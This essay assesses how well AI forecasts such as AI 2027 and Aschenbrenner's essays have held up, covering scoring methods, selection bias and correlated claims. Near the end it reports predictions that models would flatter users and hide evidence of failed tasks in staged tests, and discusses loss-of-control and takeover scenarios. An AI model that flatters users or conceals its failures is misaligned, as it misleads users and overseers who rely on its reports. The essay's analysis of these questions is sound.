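Other sceptics have made riskier predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of 2027 AI will not substantially speed up software projects or outperform most programmers. It also predicts no important scientific breakthroughs from AI "except by accident". Some evidence supported the post when it appeared, as a randomised trial by METR had found that experienced developers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The claims look much weaker now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR thinks that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

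Lifland agreed with most of the post's predictions as a description of the median case, so scoring them would do little to show whether he or the post was right about AI's future.

### What scorers made of older futurists

Similar disagreements came up over predictions made decades earlier. Arb, the consultancy run by Leech and Yagudin, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded that the record of such futurists looked fine. The blogger Dan Luu scored a different set of futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of their predictions were wrong.

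Scorers can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different people to assess or by treating partly correct claims differently. Arb gave 2 points for a claim that was clearly right, 1 for an ambiguous claim or near miss, and 0 for one that was clearly wrong. According to *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, Asimov averaged 0.82. If 30% of his claims were ambiguous (an invented figure), then 26% were clearly right and 44% clearly wrong. A strict scorer would report that 26% were correct, while one who counted ambiguous claims as correct would report 56%.

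Arb also rated how hard each prediction was, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something no trend pointed to, and multiplied the two ratings. This rewards people for predicting surprising things, but very different forecasters can end up with the same average.

| Kind of claim | Difficulty | Share clearly right, with the rest wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already widely known | 1 | 100% | 2 |
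| Expert consensus | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| No trend to go on | 5 | 20% | 2 |

The last forecaster's record may show that someone can foresee surprising developments, but four out of five of their earlier claims were wrong, which is a reason for caution about acting on the next one.

Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 on this scale and Asimov 2.50. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while the scored part of Kokotajlo's scenario covered just over three years, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about who was the better forecaster.

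### Luck, timing and repeated credit

People usually start checking a writer's old predictions after some of them have come true. If 200 people write scenarios and each has a 2% chance of looking brilliant by luck, about four will, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Open Philanthropy found people similarly selecting examples by outcome in arguments about long-range forecasting, where optimists list old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list famous failures.

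Collections such as *2025 in AI predictions* help because they include people who weren't chosen for being right. One failed forecast in it was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%. Kokotajlo also knew people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected human-level AI by now.

*AI 2027* is better evidence about Kokotajlo's forecasting skill than his first scenario, because readers already knew who he was when it came out, so nobody could have singled it out afterwards for being accurate. Events have moved at about three-quarters of the pace it predicted, which is a respectable result for a second attempt, though most of the predictions that made it famous are about 2027 and later.

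Counting claims also exaggerates how much evidence there is. Many of Kokotajlo's 35 claims depended on language models continuing to improve as developers made them larger, so one correct idea earned credit repeatedly. If n claims all have the same correlation r with each other, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 35 claims and a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the answer is about three.

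Forecasts are also hard to score when they get the event right but the timing wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that American chip restrictions would come in about three years, but they came roughly a year and a half earlier than that. Whether his forecast counts as correct depends on how strictly one scores the date. A government that used it to plan its own chip policy might have found it useful or might have acted too late. Broad claims are less likely to fail this way. In 2025 Todd correctly predicted that the four main sources of AI progress would keep working, but the specific numbers he attached to that trend were too low.

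Reviewers can also score predictions too early. *How did Leopold do?* reviewed *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It called AI revenue his clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that it was not yet April, so the deadline had not passed. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion between them, so the verdict now depends on whether companies' revenues are combined.

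### Concepts, and the cost of missed dates

Some defenders of scenarios think they shouldn't be judged mainly by their accuracy. Kokotajlo told Collier that he wanted scenarios to complement ordinary forecasts. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but writing out the steps can show that an outcome makes more sense than it seemed to, or that it is incoherent. Doing so also led him to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings and place in the world, before chatbots were good enough to be worth asking.

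Lifland has said that the main value of work like *AI 2027* is its frameworks, not its specific numbers. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but their predictions should still be checked, and *AI 2027* states on its front page, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Vivid concepts can also mislead. The idea of separate internets filled with AI propaganda was as concrete as the idea of agents, but it hardly happened, so a government that prepared for both in 2021 would have misdirected some of its effort.

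Abramovitch expects the scenario's boldest claims to be wrong even if they get twice as long to come true, and he fears that such false alarms will damage the credibility of everyone who works on AI safety. One of those claims is that a robot economy will have spread over large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that it would cover less than 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032. Lifland thought Abramovitch would probably win, but saw about a 33% chance that he would lose.

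Lifland shares the worry to some extent. But so far, people discussing the scenario have mostly asked whether events are moving in its direction, and many have understood that it was not a confident prediction of one date. Lifland expects many readers to give the scenario some credit if OpenBrain's real counterparts stop needing most of their human researchers in 2030 instead of 2027. That seems right for a three-year delay, but the November update has made a miss more damaging. The update again named 2027, this time as an actual expectation, and used it to argue for an urgent pause in AI development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Unlike most of the original story, this forecast has a probability and a deadline, so anyone can score it in just over a year.

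### Which parts have a record

Some big-picture reasoning about AI has now been tested. Kokotajlo foresaw the move from chatbots to agents, and Cotra foresaw the growth in spending on computation, both when many forecasters expected much less. Their record on dates is mixed, and scenario writers have been less reliable about how governments, companies and voters would respond.

There is only a little evidence about possible early signs of loss of control. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 models would flatter their users and, in staged tests, sometimes hide evidence that they had failed at a task. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that much of its description of how companies train models was already true when the scenario came out, which made it an easy prediction. *AI 2027* also predicted that models in everyday use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024.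 The project lists a later incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", as a possible counterexample, since users had only partly provoked it.

None of this tests whether a much more capable system would escape control. The decisive events in the scenario happen after AI has taken over AI research, and the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will keep control is equally untested. *Second Thoughts* argued that the two views would lead to similar predictions until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland disagreed and expects useful evidence before then, but doubts that it will be obvious enough to change many minds.

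Kokotajlo's good record on capabilities is a reason to listen to him about when such systems might arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would do. Cotra's model got most of its inputs right and still went wrong because of one rate, which researchers could measure and later correct. The argument for loss of control depends on inputs such as how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable, and nobody has yet measured rates for those.
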